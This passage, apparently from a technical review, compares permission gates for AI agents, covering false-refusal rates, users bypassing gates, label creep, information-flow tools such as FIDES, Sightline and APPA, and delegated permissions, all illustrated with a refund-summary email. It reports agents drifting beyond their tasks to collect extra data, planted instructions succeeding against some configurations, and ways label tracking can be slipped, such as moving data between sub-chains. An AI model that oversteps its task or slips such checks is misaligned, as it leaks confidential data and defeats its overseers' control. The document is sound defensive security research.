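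These rates don't show how often agents drift in ordinary offices, because Cao and colleagues deliberately selected tasks that tempt agents, keeping a task only if at least two of eight trial runs took a shortcut. They also counted only the shortcuts they had listed in advance, so the rates could be too low for models that found others.

Collecting too much data was the most common kind of drift, and it usually happened in the first half of a run. This is awkward for a gate that concentrates on the final action. Suppose the refund agent searches the manager's mailbox to find out why one refund was so large:

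- A gate that assumed the worst tool within reach has already approved the session as class 3, so it lets the search run.
- A session label rises if the emails are sensitive, but the agent still reads them.
- A check at the point of commitment sees only the email to the accountant, unless the office treats reading a mailbox as a commitment.
- A plan made from the request would probably not include the mailbox, so the gate would refuse the search or send it to a reviewer.

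However, planning alone may make agents less able to complete their tasks. Cao and colleagues also ran four of the models in a standard framework that writes a plan before carrying it out. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, drift fell from 61% of runs to 8%. But among the runs that stayed within the limits, the share that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%, so much of the apparent gain in safety came from the agent getting less done.

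## How often does each rule refuse legitimate work?

Schneider and colleagues counted how often their Most Restrictive Set algorithm blocks a combination of tools. They ran it on every possible pair and set of three from their catalogue of 32 tools, which are governed by 16 policies.

| Combinations | Number | Blocked in clearance mode | Blocked in taint mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of policies | 120 | 79.2% | 42.5% |
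| Sets of three policies | 560 | 95.5% | 60.5% |
| Pairs of tools, counted in both orders | 992 | 71.0% | 32.5% |
| Sets of three tools | 4,960 | 90.7% | 47.4% |

The refusal rates rise with the number of tools because adding a tool cannot make a rejected set acceptable. The refund chain uses four policies, and of the 1,820 possible sets of four, the same rules would block 99.1% in clearance mode and 72.8% in taint mode.

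Schneider and colleagues counted combinations of policies, not pieces of work that somebody wanted done, so these figures are not false-refusal rates. Their count gives equal weight to a database query followed by a script, which an office might run every day, and an air-gapped laboratory connected to Slack, which should always be blocked.

The rates also depend on how the catalogue is labelled, as Schneider and colleagues acknowledge. In clearance mode, all 25 pairs that pass consist of two policies with the same classification. If an organisation raised the four internal policies that send nothing out (reading the wiki, planning, scheduling and managing working copies of code) to confidential, 49 pairs would pass. The block rate would fall from 79.2% to 59.2%, even though the tools themselves had not changed.

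An organisation's own refusal rate could be almost anything, depending on what its agents do. Neither mode would block a team whose agents only query the database and run scripts, but a team that emails summaries of customer data to outsiders would have every chain blocked. Simulations of label creep, the spread of high sensitivity labels to later work, have a similar limitation. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) measures lost utility as the share of calls that carry a high label, whether or not a gate would refuse them.

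### Measuring false refusals on tasks

To measure the true rate at which a rule refuses legitimate work, researchers need a sample of tasks that people want done, and they need to decide in advance which calls are legitimate for each task. They can then count the legitimate calls and tasks that the rule refuses. They also need some dangerous calls, to count how many the rule allows.

*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) pairs illegitimate requests with legitimate ones in a simulated shop. In one scenario, a customer tries to persuade an agent to send a refund to a new gift card at an outside email address without the required approval. In the matching task, the customer wants the refund on a gift card already attached to the account. The agent's score for refusing the first request is proportional to how well it handles the second, so an agent that refuses both scores zero.

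Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, come closer to measuring how often the gate itself refuses legitimate work. They used the reference solutions for AgentDojo's 97 tasks to work out which calls each task needs or may reasonably make. They offered these calls to five gates, along with thousands of calls that the tasks didn't need. They also had an agent do the tasks with and without each gate. In the results below, Claude Sonnet 5 made each gate's decisions.

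| Gate | Legitimate calls refused | Unneeded calls allowed, weighted by harm | Tasks finished without the gate | Tasks finished with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's auto mode | 1.3–2.5% | 30.1% | 92.4% | 89.0% |
| Permission Assistant | 5.4% | 8.1% | 85.6% | 74.2% |
| Progent | 13.3% | 10.3% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| AC4A | 29.4% | 11.1% | 85.6% | 50.5% |
| CaMeL | 32.3% | 9.0% | 86.6% | 64.9% |

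The first column covers the 316 legitimate calls for which all five gates have results. Auto mode refused the fewest of them, but it also allowed far more of the calls that no task needed.

How often a gate refuses calls is a poor guide to how many tasks it makes fail. Progent, which writes a list of permitted calls for each task and updates it along the way, refused more than twice as many legitimate calls as Permission Assistant but didn't reduce the number of tasks completed overall. Many of the legitimate calls were optional or came in an order that the agent might never try. But a single refusal can make a task fail if it blocks a call the task needs.

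All five gates judge individual calls, so these results give no rate for the worst-case rule. Sharma and colleagues designed their test so that adding another gate takes only one piece of connecting software. Somebody could label AgentDojo's tools and then run the Most Restrictive Set algorithm on the same tasks. The result would depend on those labels, but it would at least be a count of tasks.

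Settings matter as much as the choice of gate. In a test of 50 legitimate actions reported in *Parallax* (2026), one gate blocked none at its default settings and 18 at maximum security. Fourteen of those 18 blocks came from a classifier trained to spot planted instructions in ordinary text, which wrongly flagged harmless file changes, emails and web requests as attacks. The kind of work matters too. Auto mode's false-refusal rate was 0.4% on everyday calls by Anthropic's staff, but 31.9% on the actions it reviewed in Ji and colleagues' deliberately vague tasks.

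### How errors build up over a chain

If a per-step gate wrongly stops a share *p* of legitimate calls, the chance that it interrupts a legitimate chain of *n* calls at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

At 0.4% and 50 calls, this is about 18%.

The same formula applies to a worst-case gate, with *p* replaced by the share of calls that the gate wrongly ranks high. If that share is 2%, the gate puts a harmless chain of 20 calls in too high a class about 33% of the time. This error can't affect the refund chain because its email already puts it in the top class.

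The 2% is an assumption and may be too low. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had a language model label tools by their likely consequences, using only their names, descriptions and input formats. A rule that used these labels to ban one kind of action would have wrongly stopped 4% of the tools outside that category and missed 14% of those inside it. Yan deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the error rates might be lower for an ordinary catalogue. At 4%, the chance of at least one wrongful refusal in a 20-call chain would be 56%.

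Both calculations assume that errors are independent and equally likely on every call. In practice, refusals tend to cluster. *Permission Denied* (2026) describes coding agents working under strict security settings. A third of the runs (675 of 2,051) hit at least one block, but five of the 88 tasks accounted for half of all blocked actions. Runs that hit a network restriction averaged 10.5 network blocks, mostly because the agent kept trying. These blocks came from fixed restrictions rather than misjudgements, but a gate's mistakes can repeat in the same way. Sharma and colleagues point out that one error in a task's policy affects every call the policy covers.

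When errors cluster, the same number of them interrupts fewer chains. Over 1,000 chains of 50 calls each, an error rate of 0.4% means the gate makes 200 false refusals. These interrupt about 182 chains if they are independent, but at most 20 if they come in bunches of ten within a chain. Since 200 errors can't interrupt more than 200 chains, the formula's 18% is close to the maximum of 20%.

A worst-case gate that labels tools will also repeat its mistakes, because a wrongly labelled tool is wrong every time the agent uses it. The chance of classing a chain too high therefore depends on how many different tools it uses. With a 2% labelling error rate, a chain of 20 calls that uses only five tools has about a 10% chance of being classed too high, compared with about 33% if every call used a different tool.

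The only public figure from a company's ordinary work comes from Anthropic, which reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto have included a refusal by auto mode since mid-May 2026. The formula would give 10% if every session had 26 calls and every refusal were false, but Anthropic doesn't report how long the sessions were or how many of the refusals were correct. The figure would be the same if every refusal had been a mistake, so it can't show by itself that auto mode does useful work without slowing legitimate tasks, though Anthropic presents it as evidence of this.

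### Retries, questions and refused tasks

At best, a false refusal only makes the agent retry, which Anthropic says is typical of auto mode. A gate can therefore refuse actions in many tasks without making those tasks fail. *AGATE* (2026) describes a gate that tracks where data came from. The gate refused at least one action in six of 11 legitimate file-processing tasks, often because the agent was reusing content it was allowed to reuse. The paper notes that this figure is not the task failure rate.

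A retry helps only if the agent has another permitted way to do the task. An agent that can't open a file with one command may be able to open it with another, but if the gate blocks anything sent to the accountant, the agent can't deliver the summary by rewording the call.

Asking a person takes longer. In Yan's study, people supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Those who had to approve all 18 spent an average of 142 seconds, or about 8 seconds per approval, and those who had to approve only ten spent 120 seconds, or 12 per approval. Removing eight approvals saved only 22 seconds, perhaps because the remaining ones were harder. The study didn't include the time an agent might spend waiting for a person to become available.

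People make false refusals too. The participants who approved every action blocked about 6% of those that the assigned task required.

Refusing a task is the most disruptive outcome, because somebody then has to do the work by hand or go without it. Under the worst-case rule, every refusal stops the whole task.

### Expected cost for the refund chain

The following comparison estimates how many minutes of staff time each rule takes up per refund request. The error rates come from the 80 volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' approval study. The times, including the minutes counted for a leak, are guesses that an office should replace with its own.

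- Under the per-step rule, a person sees the finished email and its history, and takes two minutes to decide. Volunteers who saw this much refused 14.2% of good requests and approved 24.2% of bad ones.
- Under the worst-case rule, the person sees only the request and a plan, and takes one minute. Volunteers who saw only a short description refused 8.3% of good requests and approved 55.0% of bad ones.
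- If the person refuses only the email, somebody checks the draft and sends it by hand in five minutes. If the person refuses the whole chain, doing the job by hand takes 30 minutes.
- One request in 1,000 would lead to a bad email, such as one with the customer table attached. The leak would cost the firm 100 hours of work.

The automatic reviewer also checks the database query under the per-step rule. It wrongly refuses only 0.4% of legitimate requests, and each retry takes one minute, so its mistakes add less than a second on average.

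| | Per-step rule | Worst-case rule that asks a person | Most Restrictive Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Expected work after a false refusal | 0.142 × 5 = 0.7 | 0.083 × 30 = 2.5 | 30.0 |
| Expected cost of leaks | 1.5 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Total minutes per request | 4.2 | 6.8 | 30.0 |

The last column assumes that the algorithm refuses every refund chain, as it would given the labels in its catalogue. It also assumes that a person who does the job by hand never sends the wrong file, which is optimistic.

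On these numbers, the per-step rule takes the least time, mainly because a refusal leaves a finished draft. It is only slightly ahead of a worst-case gate that requires a person's approval. The worst-case gate would take less time on legitimate requests if doing the job by hand took less than about 20 minutes, or if the summary had to go to two accountants in separate emails, which would require two approvals under the per-step gate.

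On legitimate requests, refusing every chain takes about 27 minutes longer per request than the per-step rule. That is worthwhile only if a leak does harm equivalent to more than about 1,900 hours of work, roughly a year's work for one person. Losing the whole customer table could easily do that much harm. If one request in 100 led to a bad email instead of one in 1,000, the threshold would fall to about 190 hours.

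The comparison leaves out any harm from reading the customer records. Office staff rarely see a bad request, so they would probably refuse fewer requests of both kinds than the volunteers did.

### The argument that over-blocking is recoverable

Schneider and colleagues defend their algorithm's strictness by comparing the two kinds of error. Their argument has four premises:

1. Blocking a legitimate chain disrupts the user, but the organisation can see the block, find the policy that caused it and correct that policy.
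2. An organisation can't undo the harm from an unsafe chain that gets through.
3. A gate should accept more of the recoverable error in order to avoid the unrecoverable one.
4. Running the algorithm all the time costs little, because it almost always permits chains whose tools share a classification.

They conclude that running the algorithm on every session is a safe default. They also suggest that an organisation could instead turn it on or tighten it only when tests show that a model has reached a certain level of dangerous capability.

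The first premise is partly right, because the algorithm records which policy blocked a chain, and this makes a false refusal easier to investigate than a silent failure. But the algorithm can't distinguish a false refusal from a correct one, so a person has to examine each block. The developer whose chain was blocked has the strongest reason to want the policy changed, but only the policy's owner can change it, and the owner may gain nothing by doing so. A correction next week also doesn't help an accountant who needs the summary today.

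Correcting the policy can also create the error that the argument is meant to prevent. To let the refund summary through, the firm would have to relax the rules that keep confidential data away from tools that send data outside. The same change would let the agent send the whole customer table, because the algorithm treats the two emails the same way.

The second premise holds for leaked data and for most payments, but much of what the algorithm blocks involves neither. Clearance mode blocks 95 pairs of policies and taint mode blocks 51. The 44 pairs that only clearance mode blocks contain no tool that sends data outside the organisation. One of them is reading the wiki and querying the database, where a mistake might put confidential data in an internal tool with weaker protection. That could break the law in a regulated firm, but the firm has a good chance of containing the mistake. The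 argument therefore supports taint mode more strongly than clearance mode, which is the default.

The third premise needs numbers to support it. A small, recoverable loss on every request can add up to more harm than a large, unrecoverable loss that almost never occurs, and the refund example could favour either rule, depending on how much harm a leak would do.

The algorithm refuses little legitimate work only if most useful chains stay within one classification level, where chains nearly always pass. Schneider and colleagues give no evidence that most do. The refund chain spans two levels, and the 22 tools they modelled on a production coding agent span all four.

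### When users switch the gate off

The argument also depends on people leaving the gate on. If false refusals lead someone to switch it off, it blocks nothing, so over-blocking can cause the harm it was supposed to prevent.

Users of coding agents do switch off gates that interrupt them. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and that 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told the software to stop asking about shell commands. As of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any program.

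In Amazon's Kiro, 13.4% of command-line sessions in a one-week sample started with every tool trusted. Giri and Raina attribute this to approval prompts, and quote users who complained that constant approvals broke their concentration. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar choice in Codex, where users previously had to approve actions frequently or give the agent full access.

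Suppose a strict gate catches every dangerous action when it is on, but users bypass it in 25% of sessions, while a more lenient gate is never bypassed but misses 17% of dangerous actions. If dangerous actions are equally common in all sessions, the strict gate lets through 25% of them and the lenient one 17%. With Kiro's bypass rate of 13.4%, the strict gate would do better. The recoverability argument therefore still holds with some bypassing, but perhaps not with as much as Anthropic observed.

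The bypass figures are imperfect evidence against the worst-case rule because they come from per-step gates that prompted users too often, and people might react differently to a gate that prompts once or refuses outright. The figures also don't record why each user bypassed the checks. Some developers may do so because the agent works in a sandbox where it can do little damage. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) gave agents more freedom inside a limited workspace, but one described clicking through repeated prompts without looking closely, and another sometimes went straight to bypassing permissions.

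Growing trust may also explain part of the bypassing. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users auto-approve everything in about 20% of sessions and give Claude Code more autonomy as they gain experience. A user who has seen hundreds of harmless sessions might stop checking even if the gate had never wrongly refused anything.

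Both companies have changed their products since collecting these figures. Claude Code now starts in auto mode by default, and Kiro offers an automatic review in place of most prompts. Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. If fewer people now bypass the checks, that would support the view that interruptions caused the bypassing, but neither company has published a comparable figure since the change.

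A strict gate that asked for permission instead of refusing would be easier to use but would give less protection. One group in Yan's study set their own standing rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "never" for only 16 of 140 rules and "ask" for 114. When the assistant later went beyond its task and asked for permission, they approved 133 of 199 requests.

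An organisation can also take the decision away from individual users. Garner Health, for example, used centrally managed settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Stricter central control could stop people from turning a gate off, and in a finance department it probably should. But central control covers only the agent's actions. If the gate keeps refusing the refund summary, an employee with access to the database can export the records and email them to the accountant from her own account, where the gate can't check them.

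## How can a chain-level gate refuse less without missing more?

A chain-level gate over-refuses mainly because of label creep, the spread of high sensitivity labels to work that doesn't need them. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to Sabelfeld and Myers (2003). Suppose the refund agent queries the customer database, which makes its session confidential. An hour later, somebody asks it to email the office's opening hours to a supplier. The message contains no customer information, but the agent wrote it with the customer records still in its context, the text a model reads before it answers. The gate therefore labels the message confidential and blocks it.

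With ordinary software, an analyst can often show from the code that the opening hours did not depend on the customer records. Nobody can show this for a language model's output, because the model mixes everything in its context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) concludes that, for now, a gate must treat a model's output as carrying the labels of all its inputs. When that output enters the next context, its labels pass to the next output too.

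The assumption that an input affects the output is usually right for a single model call. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined prompts from 2,103 groups of related open-source projects and found that only 12–14% of the inputs had no visible effect on the output. But a programmer writes such a prompt for one purpose, while an office agent that works all day probably collects much more irrelevant material.

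### Splitting the chain

Schneider and colleagues advise organisations to split long chains into sub-chains and run the Most Restrictive Set algorithm on each. They haven't tested this, but the refund chain shows how it could help. In clearance mode, the algorithm rejects the wiki reader, the database and the script as a single chain, because the wiki reader is classified only as internal. If the office puts the wiki reader in its own sub-chain, both sub-chains pass. The text of the policy page can still move into the second sub-chain, since tools cleared for confidential data may handle internal material.

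Splitting a chain into sub-chains creates a new risk when data moves between them. The algorithm can accept a classification for the data a sub-chain starts with, but if nobody supplies one, it treats that data as public. An agent could then copy the customer table in one sub-chain and post it to Slack in the next, and the algorithm would approve both, even though it is designed to block that combination.

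To prevent this, the office has to carry the data's label from one sub-chain to the next. Any sub-chain that sends out the refund summary then starts as confidential, and the algorithm rejects it just as it rejected the whole chain. Splitting the chain helps when the sub-chains share no data, or when data moves only to tools with the same or a higher classification.

### Giving sensitive tools to separate agents

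An office can also divide the work among several agents, each with its own context. Gregory and colleagues studied this with a simulation that used no language model. They generated random tasks of 4 to 20 tool calls, with some calls depending on the results of others, and distributed the calls among agents. Some calls introduced a high label. An agent that received high-label material kept the label for the rest of the task and attached it to everything it sent. The researchers measured the share of calls that introduced a high label or ran under one.

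The share of calls given a high label depended on how the agents were linked. With five agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, it was about five percentage points higher in a star layout, where a coordinator relays the messages, than in an ideal layout with only the direct links the task needed. The coordinator picks up the label from the first sensitive message it relays and attaches it to everything it sends afterwards. The share was about four points above the ideal in a hierarchy and about three in a ring. A mesh, in which every agent can message every other, matched the ideal.

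Using more agents also reduced the spread, but it adds links that somebody has to monitor. A mesh of five agents has 10 links, and a mesh of 20 has 190. Gregory and colleagues suggest that a sparser random network could come close to a mesh with 70% fewer links. But the five-agent example they tested had 70% of the possible links, so it had only 30% fewer.

Giving the sensitive calls to a few agents reduced the spread in every layout. A firm could have one agent handle customer data and another handle general correspondence, so that the second could email the supplier without being refused. But an attacker who takes over the customer-data agent can reach all the sensitive tools.

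No layout removed the loss completely, partly because the measure includes the sensitive calls themselves. If ten of 20 calls are sensitive, the loss can't fall below 50%. Layouts are also limited in practice because a call that uses sensitive results carries their label whichever agent makes it. In the refund chain, the script and the email both depend on the database query, so they stay confidential even if other agents make them.

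### Tracking which inputs mattered

A more precise gate would keep only the labels of inputs that influenced the output. Siddiqui and colleagues do this by running the model again. Let *U* measure how well a set of documents predicts the model's original answer. Their method looks for a set with a lower label for which

*U*(all documents) − *U*(lower-label documents) ≤ *λ*,

where *λ* is a small tolerance. The model then writes a new answer from those documents alone, and the new answer gets the lower label. If someone asks the refund agent what the policy says about partial refunds, the policy page predicts the answer as well as the page and the customer records together. The new answer is therefore internal.

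If the method misjudges which documents mattered, the answer may be worse, but it can't quote a record that the model wasn't given on the second run. In a test on agent conversations, the method gave a less restrictive label in more than 85% of cases than a baseline in which the model predicted the label itself. The method needs at least one extra model run whenever the label can be lowered.

Sightline keeps the original answer and removes labels from it. It examines the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each word draws on earlier ones. Models attend to many inputs they don't use, so Xu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on labelled examples to recognise the attention patterns that indicate use. Sightline drops the labels of inputs that the classifier scores below a threshold.

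The threshold comes from inputs known to have affected an output. For a target error rate *α* and *n* such inputs, Sightline uses the *k*-th lowest score, where

*k* = ⌊*α*(*n* + 1)⌋.

With 999 known influences and a target of 1%, *k* is 10. If new work resembles the examples, a real influence will score below the tenth-lowest example at most 1% of the time.

Other methods, such as *GIF* (2026), measure how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. Xu and colleagues show that this signal shrinks with 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave its answer. Suppose an agent reads a customer's record and answers "eligible" with near certainty. A tiny change to the record hardly affects that certainty, so the record seems irrelevant even though it decided the answer. On the outputs where models were most confident, GIF ranked a real influence above an unused input 62.5%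 to 75.3% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 90.9% to 96.0% for Sightline.

Xu and colleagues also tested Sightline on an agent running the open model Qwen3-8B under attack in AgentDojo. The test covered 517 pairs of inputs and tool calls from 106 episodes (single runs of the agent on a task). Sightline removed 50.0% of the label creep (labels that came from inputs with no effect on the call), while the best alternative removed 38.3%. Sightline's episode miss rate was 3.9%.

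A miss here means that Sightline drops the label of an input that did affect the call. It causes the gate to miss only if that label was the reason to stop the call. The 3.9% is the chance of dropping the label of one real influence, drawn at random from a random episode. The share of episodes with at least one dropped label could be much higher. In a chain with 20 real influences, independent errors at that rate would drop at least one label about 55% of the time. The share would be lower if errors cluster, as Xu and colleagues say they tend to.

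When a gate used Sightline's labels to block actions based on untrusted data, none of the 34 attack calls got through. With so few calls, the true miss rate could still be about 8%. The test also covered only planted instructions, not leaks of confidential data. The calibration depends on future work resembling past work, but an attacker can deliberately write text unlike any of the examples.

Sightline takes less than a quarter of a second per call, but it needs access to the model's attention, which commercial models don't expose. For those models, Xu and colleagues instead have an open model read the same prompt and answer. In tests that treated open models as closed, the substitution changed the accuracy score by −4.2 to +3.2 points.

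Neither method would help with the refund email itself. The summary really does depend on the customer records, so accurate tracking keeps it confidential.

### Hiding data from the planner

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that hides some tool results from the planner, the model that chooses the tool calls. If a result has a more restrictive label than the planner's context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.

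In the refund chain, the planner would see a variable name such as "query_result_1" instead of the customer records. It could tell the script to process that variable and the email tool to send the script's output, which would be in another variable. FIDES inserts the real contents when each call runs and checks each argument's label separately. The refund email would still contain confidential data, but the planner's context would keep its earlier label, so the email to the supplier could go out.

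A planner sometimes needs information stored in a variable. FIDES can use an isolated model, which has no tools, to read or summarise the variable. The model's output goes into a new variable with the labels of everything the model read, so an agent can't remove a label by having a model rephrase the data.

FIDES can also restrict the isolated model to a yes-or-no answer. A policy may let the planner see that answer because it reveals so little, but twenty such answers are enough to identify one customer among a million.

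FIDES can label data with a list of the people who may read it, as well as a level such as "confidential". When it combines data from two sources, only people on both lists may read the result. If the accountant is on the list for refund records, the summary can go to her but not to a stranger. The label doesn't limit how much data she receives, so the agent could also send her every refund record.

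Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the share of tasks completed when nobody attacked the agent.

| Type of task | Ordinary planner, no label checks | Ordinary planner, label checks | FIDES, label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

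In three of the four areas, hiding data in variables recovered some of the task completions lost to the checks. It did worse in travel, where the policy already allowed many of the necessary calls and GPT-4o had trouble using variables. On average, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary planner with the same kind of checks, and 16 points more with o1, a stronger reasoning model. Newer models may well use variables better.

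No attack broke the policy with the label checks on, but 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES with them off, because the planner could open a variable and read the planted text. So the label checks are still needed, although hiding data makes them less disruptive.

The experiment hid data only because it was untrusted, so it doesn't show how many tasks FIDES would complete if it also hid confidential data. The isolated model can also be manipulated. For example, text planted in an email could make the model return an empty summary, although the text can't make the planner send the email elsewhere.

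### Lowering a label on purpose

None of these methods lets the agent send out a harmless result that it actually derived from confidential data. Something trusted has to lower the result's label first, which security researchers call declassification. This is the most direct remedy for over-refusal but also the easiest to misuse, because if a label is wrongly lowered, the gate approves the release of confidential data.

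A program can make the decision if the permitted result is narrow enough. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes trusted code that releases a value only in a fixed form and only for one destination. A model may propose the value, but the code converts it to a standard form and checks it. A date range or an item from a fixed list can pass, while a free-text explanation keeps its original label.

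Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, built a gate that looks for ways to make a blocked call acceptable. Further reading can never make it safe to send data out, as they prove, because each new input either tightens the session's label or leaves it unchanged. APPA therefore searches four other options:

- **A missing step.** If a call requires an earlier action, such as a backup, the agent can do that first.
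- **Approval of one exact call.** A person, a fixed rule or another model can approve the call as written. The approval works once and doesn't change the session's label, so the next email needs its own approval.
- **A trusted transformation.** A registered program can produce a cleaned copy, for instance with personal details removed. The organisation decides in advance which label the program accepts and which label its output gets.
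- **A temporary branch.** A copy of the agent reads the sensitive or untrusted material and returns an answer in a form fixed beforehand. APPA then discards the copy's context, so the main agent never sees the material.

A branch can return yes or no, a number within set limits or an item from a fixed list, but not free text. This makes it hard to pass an instruction out of the branch, but the answer may still be false or secret. A six-digit number, for example, could be a refund total or a customer's passcode. APPA therefore releases the answer under a lower label only if the organisation has explicitly authorised that. Discarding a branch doesn't undo actions it has already taken, such as sending an email.

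Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA on 20 corporate scenarios with three models, running each scenario ten times per model. The agents completed 88% to 90% of the runs, and no attack succeeded. With permissive settings, the agents completed 90.0% to 92.5% of the runs, but 30.0% to 39.5% of the attacks succeeded.

They also tested APPA with parts removed. With the GPT-5.6 Luna model, the completion rate fell from 88% to 56.5% without branches, and to 35.0% without the plans for resolving a refusal. No attack succeeded in either case. In these scenarios, the branches and plans helped the agent complete more tasks without making it less safe. But the scenarios specifically test problems APPA was built to solve, and repeated runs of 20 scenarios are weak evidence about other kinds of work.

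The results also depend on correct approvals and transformations. If APPA sends many calls to a person, that person may approve dangerous ones, as the testers did with most of the dangerous commands they saw. A faulty transformation is worse in that it repeats the same mistake every time it runs.

### Redesigning the refund chain

The finance department could combine several of these methods:

1. The agent reads the policy page as before.
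2. It queries last month's refunds. The system stores the records in a confidential variable, and the planner sees only the variable's name.
3. A fixed script, which somebody at the firm has reviewed, turns the records into a table. The table gives the month and, for each category on a fixed list, the number of refunds and their total value. It contains no free text.
4. A trusted check confirms that the table came from that script and that every field has the expected form. It also rejects any category with fewer than, say, five refunds, since the total for a single refund would reveal what one customer got back. If the table passes, the check releases a copy labelled internal, for use only in an email to the accountant.
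5. The system puts the copy into a standard email and takes the accountant's address from the firm's approved contacts. A person sees the finished message and approves it.

The approval covers sending that text to that address once. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a similar one-time release that also records the versions of the source files and has a deadline. An unclear reply from the mail server still uses up the approval, as with Agenra's quotas.

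The customer records stay confidential. If the agent tried to attach them, the gate would block the email, because the trusted check releases only the table. Text that a customer typed into a refund request can't reach the accountant either. The totals could still be wrong, for example if the agent queried the wrong month, so the person has a reason to read the message.

The redesign helps gates based on data sensitivity, but lowering the label doesn't lower the action class. The email remains in class 3, so a worst-case gate based on action classes would still require a person's approval before the chain starts.

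Even the Most Restrictive Set algorithm could approve the redesigned chain, but only after two further changes. The office would have to send the email in a separate session that starts with the table's internal label, and change the email tool's boundary control from "deny" to "restrict". The algorithm would then also allow the agent to email other internal material, so the one-time approval would have to prevent that.

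The redesign also takes time to set up. Using the earlier guesses about staff time, and assuming the trusted check never fails, each request would take about 2.7 minutes. If the script and the check took eight hours to write and review, it would take 18 requests to save that much time compared with a gate that refuses every refund chain, or a year and a half for a monthly summary.

Compared with the ordinary per-step gate, the redesign would save only about a minute and a half per request, all of it by preventing leaks, so the firm would need about 330 requests to recover the time spent on it. If one request in 100 led to a bad email instead of one in 1,000, it would need about 33. The firm could also recover that time sooner by using the same check for other summaries of customer data.

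## How do delegated permissions change the decision?

So far, one person has given the refund task to one agent. In many systems, that agent then passes part of the work to a subagent, a second agent that does one job and reports back. The office agent might tell a mail subagent to send the summary. Delegation is the passing of authority from a person to an agent, or from one agent to another. Its scope is the actions and targets the authority covers and how long it lasts. The gate has to work out whose authority a call relies on, as well as how much harm the call could do.

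### Scopes and ceilings

Adding a step to a chain may raise its highest action class but never lowers it. Delegation can't expand the authority behind the chain, and may shrink it, because nobody can pass on authority they don't have. *Agent-ZTA* (2026), which describes a security model for groups of agents, treats this limit on delegation as an established principle. An agent may therefore do only what every delegation leading to it allows.

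An organisation can also give each person or agent a ceiling, which is the highest action class they may authorise or carry out. Let *S*₀ and *k*₀ be the user's scope and ceiling, and let *S*₁ to *S*ₘ and *k*₁ to *k*ₘ be those of the agents along the path. A chain of calls *a*₁ to *a*ₙ passes the combined test if

- every *a*ᵢ is in *S*₀ ∩ *S*₁ ∩ … ∩ *S*ₘ, and
- max(*c*(*a*₁), …, *c*(*a*ₙ)) ≤ min(*k*₀, …, *k*ₘ).

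Suppose the finance department has set these limits:

| | Tools in scope | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Finance manager | All four | 3 |
| Office agent | All four | 2 |
| Mail subagent | Mail only | 3 |

The office agent may use the mail tool only for messages inside the company, but it tells the subagent to email the accountant. The email passes the first condition, because all three have the mail tool in scope. It fails the second, because it is class 3 and the lowest ceiling is min(3, 2, 3) = 2. If the gate checked only the subagent's ceiling, the office agent could exceed its own limit by delegating to a subagent with a higher ceiling.

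The email can still go out if somebody with enough authority approves it. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for running many agents together, recommends getting a new grant from an independent authority rather than pretending that the parent agent delegated it. If the manager approves the email, the authority passes straight from her to the subagent, and min(3, 3) = 3. The gate sends class 3 calls to a person to get this kind of grant, which the office agent can't supply.

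The agent may still influence the manager's decision. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) describes an agent that drafts an access policy, which takes effect only if a person approves it. The agent can't change its own permissions, but it writes the text that the person approves. Similarly, when a manager signs off an email that an agent drafted, the manager is approving text the agent wrote.

A per-step gate can also apply the combined test, by comparing each call with the lowest ceiling as it arrives, even though the maximum makes the test look like a worst-case rule. If the gate is given the steps in advance, it can detect before the database query that the email will need a new grant.

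Checking each call also avoids unnecessary refusals. Suppose the office agent has a class 3 ceiling and uses a subagent with a class 1 ceiling to read the policy page. If the gate applied the lowest ceiling of any agent in the task, it would refuse the email because of a subagent that wasn't involved in sending it. The gate should use only the ceilings of the agents on the path to each call.

### Checking a grant before work starts

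A system can also check the delegation itself. In *DelegateGuard* (2026), an agent can give a subagent a grant only if the grant stays within the agent's own purpose, data labels, operations and destinations. The subagent must also be allowed fewer further delegations than the agent. In one example, an agent summarising a confidential contract may send results only to the user or to internal systems. If it tries to create a subagent that can also send data to an outside web address, the system refuses before the subagent starts.

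This requires a way to tell whether one scope is narrower than another. Reading one customer's case is clearly narrower than reading all support records, the example in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*. Other comparisons depend on local knowledge, such as whether "the firm's advisers" includes a former accountant. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which proposes a framework for agent permissions, leaves the general ordering of scopes to each field.

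Grants to subagents can also exceed the parent's authority when combined, even if none does individually. If the manager allows one email and the office agent creates two subagents with permission to send one each, together they could send two. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* therefore requires that the budgets of subagents working at the same time add up to no more than the parent has left.

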